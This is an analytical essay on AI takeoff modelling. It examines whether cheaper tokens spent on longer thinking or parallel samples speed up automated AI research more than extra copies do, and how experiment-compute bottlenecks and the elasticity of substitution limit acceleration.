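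The equation can't test premise 5, because it always gives extra thinking and extra copies the same value. At an exchange rate x of 1.4, ten times as much thinking replaces 1/1.4 OOMs of training. In the equation, each OOM of training is worth 1.4 OOMs of copies, so the extra thinking is worth ten times as many copies. To find out whether thinking or copying is better, a modeller needs to measure the value of a better-trained researcher separately from x.

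Let k be the number of OOMs of research output gained from each OOM of effective training compute, with the number of researchers fixed. For a given trained model, relative output is then

log₁₀(output) = λ × log₁₀(N) + k × min(τ/x, s)

where N is the number of researchers, λ is the parallelism exponent and τ is the OOMs of extra thinking per task. The span, s, is the largest number of OOMs of training that thinking can replace. This version assumes that the extra thinking doesn't slow the researchers down.

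These separate variables can represent runtime gains that arrive sooner than training gains, but they don't show how much x depends on the task, as in the earlier example of adding lists of numbers.

As with overtraining, the main risk of double counting comes from prices. If a modeller counts the whole fall in the price of a given score as runtime efficiency and then adds better training separately, they count part of that fall twice. One solution is to limit runtime efficiency to software that makes an existing model cheaper to run, and to count distillation and overtraining as training.

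### Tasks with a minimum quality

The third representation starts from a list of research tasks. Suppose tokens cost $10 per million and a person charges $500 for each task below. An AI system can do most of them if it thinks for long enough.

| Tokens needed to reach the minimum quality | Cost now | After a tenfold fall in price | After a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
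| 10 million | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 100 million | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| 1 billion | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| No number is enough | – | – | – |

AI is cheaper than a person for two kinds of task at first, three after a tenfold fall in token prices and four after a hundredfold fall. Only better training can make it cheaper for the last kind. Unlike the other representations, this one shows that cheaper tokens can suddenly make a task worth automating, and that the tasks not yet automated can limit progress on everything else.

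Reaching new tasks may not strengthen the loop for long. Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency (how much work AI gets from a unit of compute) and capability (how quickly AI takes over new tasks). The central estimates are 1.07 and 3.45, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Efficiency alone was too low in 37%, and capability alone was too low in 7%. Thinking that opens up new tasks could raise output sooner, but it wouldn't remove the long-run obstacle in most of the simulations where acceleration isn't sustained.

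Because Tadepalli counts better work on the same task only as efficiency, the model can't represent an acceleration driven by superhuman judgment.

A modeller may also count the same gain twice by adding new tasks reached through longer thinking on top of Tadepalli's trend in capability growth. Tadepalli estimates this growth from METR's time horizons and attributes 46% of it to software and the rest to training compute. Some of the growth in time horizons may already come from models thinking for longer.

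### When thinking beats extra copies

The second representation is the easiest to use for a break-even calculation. The numbers that follow are an illustration, with x at 1.4 and λ at 0.7. Tokens become ten times cheaper, and the developer can spend the whole saving in one of three ways:

- **More copies.** Ten times as many researchers multiply output by 10^0.7, or 5.
- **More parallel samples.** The number of researchers stays the same, but each makes ten times as many attempts at once. This is worth 0.71 OOMs of training compute, so it multiplies output by 10^(0.71k). It beats more copies if k is above 0.98, or about 1.
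- **Longer serial thinking.** Each researcher writes a chain ten times as long, which takes ten times as long. The cheaper tokens pay for ten times as many researchers at work, but each finishes a tenth as many tasks. Before any gain in quality, output falls to 10^(0.7 − 1), or 10^(−0.3), of what it was. Longer chains beat more copies only if k is above 1.4.

With longer chains, the developer has as many researchers at work as if it had bought more copies, but each result takes ten times as long. Each result therefore has to be ten times as valuable. The parallelism penalty cancels out, so the threshold is k > x for serial thinking, compared with k > λx for parallel samples.

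| Exchange rate, x | Parallelism exponent, λ | Lowest useful k for parallel samples | Lowest useful k for serial thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Nobody has measured k for AI research. Davidson argues that doubling training compute doubles a model's output per unit of compute once or twice, which implies a k between 1 and 2. Forethought guesses that better training is worth two doublings of copies, which implies a k of 1.4 when λ is 0.7. With these values, parallel samples beat extra copies, while longer chains only match them. Davidson worked on both estimates, so they are hardly independent.

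Parallel samples also need a verifier. In the 2023 survey, x for repeated sampling was 1.45 when checks took many resources and 2 when they took few, which puts the threshold between 1.0 and 1.4. Some guesses for k are below that range and others are above it, so premise 5 could be true or false even if the rest of the argument stays the same.

### The effect on r

In the simplest takeoff model, research labour grows in proportion to software. If the developer gets more from thinking than from copying, labour, still counted in copies, grows as software^m with m above 1. Each doubling of software then adds m doublings of labour, so

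effective r = r × m

With parallel samples, m is k/(λx). If k is 1.27, for example, m is 1.3. An r that is 0.8 with copies alone then rises to 1.04, just past the point at which progress accelerates.

This seemingly small change has a large effect over several doublings. With copies alone, each doubling of software takes 19% longer than the last, while with the boost each takes about 3% less time. If the first doubling takes a month in both cases, ten doublings take about 25 months with copies alone and under nine with the boost.

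This calculation treats all software progress as progress in runtime efficiency. If half of it came from other improvements that add only one doubling of labour per doubling of software, m would fall to 1.15 and the effective r to 0.92. Progress would still slow down, though less quickly.

### Why the boost is temporary

m stays constant only if thinking can keep replacing training, however cheap tokens become. If the span is one OOM of training compute and x is 1.4, the developer reaches the end of it once token prices have fallen 25-fold. After that, further savings can only go into running more copies, and m returns to 1.

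The next table rounds the 25-fold fall up to five doublings and keeps the other assumptions. Times are in months.

| Doubling of software | Copies alone | Boost with no cap | Boost that ends after five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5th | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6th | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 8th | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 10th | 4.8 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Total for all ten | 24.6 | 8.6 | 11.5 |

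The temporary boost still saves about a year, and the developer's researchers stay improved. But from the sixth doubling on, r is 0.8 again and each doubling takes longer than the last. A developer that spends its first savings on thinking never produces more than about twice as much as one that only buys copies, however far prices fall.

Training a new model doesn't renew the boost from thinking. If every model can gain at most one OOM from thinking, the new model beats the old one by the same margin whether both use thinking or neither does. For the boost to last, that limit would have to rise from one generation to the next. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores peaked at larger token counts in later groups of models, which is weak evidence that it might.

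Runtime efficiency may also stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the software until that part reaches a ceiling or another part becomes the bottleneck. Code that already gets half of the possible performance from a chip can become at most twice as fast. If two processes cost the same and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in optimising inference. Tokens could therefore get cheaper very quickly at first and then hardly at all.

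### Whether labour can replace experiments

Automated researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and on a fixed stock of chips, experiment compute may not grow. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra experiment compute. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of experiment compute.

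The table shows total research effort when experiment compute is fixed, with labour and experiments given equal weight.

| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far each company shifted from people to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

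Their first specification uses raw research compute and gives a σ of 2.58. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

Both results come from the same spending patterns. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute even as it got cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace people. But their leading models grew so quickly that experiments at that scale became more expensive relative to wages. That companies still spent a growing share on compute suggests that people can't easily replace these experiments.

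The two estimates have opposite implications for takeoff. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share of research effort is above 1. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit progress, which then accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. When σ is below 1, a boost to m makes no difference in the long run.

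Tadepalli lists a published estimate of 1.89 for r in language models and cites a figure of about two thirds for compute's share of research spending. That leaves one third for labour and reduces the effective r to 0.63, so even in the middle case m would have to be about 1.6 for progress to accelerate.

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is reliable enough to settle the matter. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second specification, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run. They give one reason to doubt the first specification. If it were right, adding training compute as a control shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it did.

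The number of experiments may also not stay fixed on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson noted that if a developer stops making its models larger, better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of software doubled the number of both researchers and experiments, the threshold would return to an r of 1 even at a σ of 0. This assumption is most plausible for experiments that mainly run existing models.

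More statistics from the same few companies are unlikely to resolve the dispute, because their researchers, chips and models all grew together. A controlled experiment could separate these effects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, or using AI instead of human labour to reduce the cost. They also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice of both. This would be the cheapest option, but it would only measure what managers believe. Another experiment could test how often results from small experiments hold at full scale, to show how many large experiments researchers need.

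### Choosing better experiments

When experiments are scarce, choosing them well can help more than running many extra copies of an automated researcher. In the *TasteVal* tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, raising Claude Opus 5 from low to max effort made it about 2.2 times as efficient with experiments.

Suppose a developer already has 100 times its original research labour but the same experiment compute. The table compares doubling the number of copies with the same 2.2-fold improvement in efficiency.

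| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling the copies | Gain from better choice of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0% | 120% |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.5% | 117% |
| σ = 1 | 41% | 48% |
| σ = 2.58 | 94% | 6% |

The harder it is to replace experiments with labour, the stronger the case for using cheap tokens to improve judgment. Whitfill and Wu leave out the benefit of better judgment because they treat all research labour as equally skilled. They also hold constant how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a researcher could predict the result of a large experiment from one a thousandth the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

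The case against long chains of thought is also weaker when experiments are scarce, because a researcher can think while waiting for a result without delaying anything. At 100 tokens a second, it could generate 8.6 million tokens during an experiment that takes a day. The threshold for serial thinking could then fall from a k of 1.4 towards about 1, the threshold for parallel samples.

All of this depends on premise 3, because longer thinking improves the experiments only if it improves judgment. The 2.2-fold gain comes from small problems with frequent feedback, and the gains in *TASTE* were much less consistent. A modeller could reasonably include the gain for short experiments but should give it less weight for choosing a three-month training run.

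### Few researchers at first, then many

Letting inference compute replace training compute also changes how takeoff begins, because the first automated researchers arrive earlier but need more compute to run. The cap limits both how much earlier they arrive and how much compute they can use.

Suppose a developer could run 20 million automated researchers if each used the normal number of tokens, as in the estimate by Chan and colleagues. Its effective training compute grows tenfold a year, while its stock of chips stays fixed.

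| | Span of one OOM, x = 1.4 | Span of three OOMs, x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest arrival, compared with no extra thinking | 1 year sooner | 3 years sooner |
| Tokens per task at that point | 25 times as many | 1 million times as many |
| Researchers the chips can run | 800,000 | 20 |
| Growth in their number as better training replaces thinking | 25-fold a year | 100-fold a year |

The second case fits the survey's figures for repeated sampling when answers are easy to check. Twenty researchers would hardly affect a company with thousands of employees. A little over a year later there would be 4,000, and after three years 20 million. Someone who watched only the first few months would see very expensive systems with little influence on progress and could easily underestimate their later influence.

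If the span is one order of magnitude, the expensive phase is shorter and much less noticeable because the first group is already large. Extreme estimates of the first researchers' cost therefore best fit work that is easy to check. For work that needs expensive experiments or unusual judgment, a modeller should expect a shorter span and expect AI systems to stay below the standard until training improves.

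Many simulations skip the phase in which each AI researcher needs a lot of inference compute. Forethought's main simulation begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a second version, AI's contribution builds up over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 18% to 32%, but this version also used a higher r and left more room for software to improve. A model that included the earlier phase would instead make the number of AI researchers depend directly on how many tokens each one needs.

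### What a modeller would need to measure

The following measurements would do most to replace guesses with evidence.

| Quantity | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| k, the value of better training | Give equal numbers of automated researchers models trained with different amounts of compute |
| x and s, the exchange rate and its span | Raise several models' thinking budgets on the same research problems until results stop improving |
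| λ, the parallelism exponent | Give groups of agents of different sizes the same problem and the same time |
| σ, how well labour replaces experiments | Randomly assign researchers and experiment compute |
| Runtime efficiency of a given model | Track the compute per token as software improves, with the hardware fixed |
| Share of research compute spent on inference | Publish company records by type of use |

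The last of these should be among the easiest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report how they divide compute among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and customers. Companies probably track most of this already, though sorting jobs into categories would take some work. Comparing internal inference with inference for customers would also help distinguish research automation from ordinary company growth.

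Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research effort at about 1 and assume that companies divide their spending efficiently. In that case, inference would have to account for more than 1/x of research spending, or about 71% at an x of 1.4, before progress sustained its own acceleration. They found no public figure for the actual share, but they quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting level, outsiders cannot tell how close this brings OpenAI to the threshold.

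Cunningham and colleagues also used reports of how much AI speeds up engineers to estimate roughly how research productivity changes with AI capability. A one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index seems to have raised productivity by about 9%, but a self-sustaining acceleration would need 15%. They think the 9% figure has been rising. A note by two of the same researchers (METR, 2026) adds that shortages of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments could each end an acceleration early, but that the evidence for any of these limits isn't overwhelming.

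Tadepalli considers the rate of efficiency progress the most valuable thing to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating in the simulations, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. But that ranking comes from a model without experiment compute or superhuman judgment. If the model included them, σ and the effect of thinking on the choice of experiments could matter just as much.
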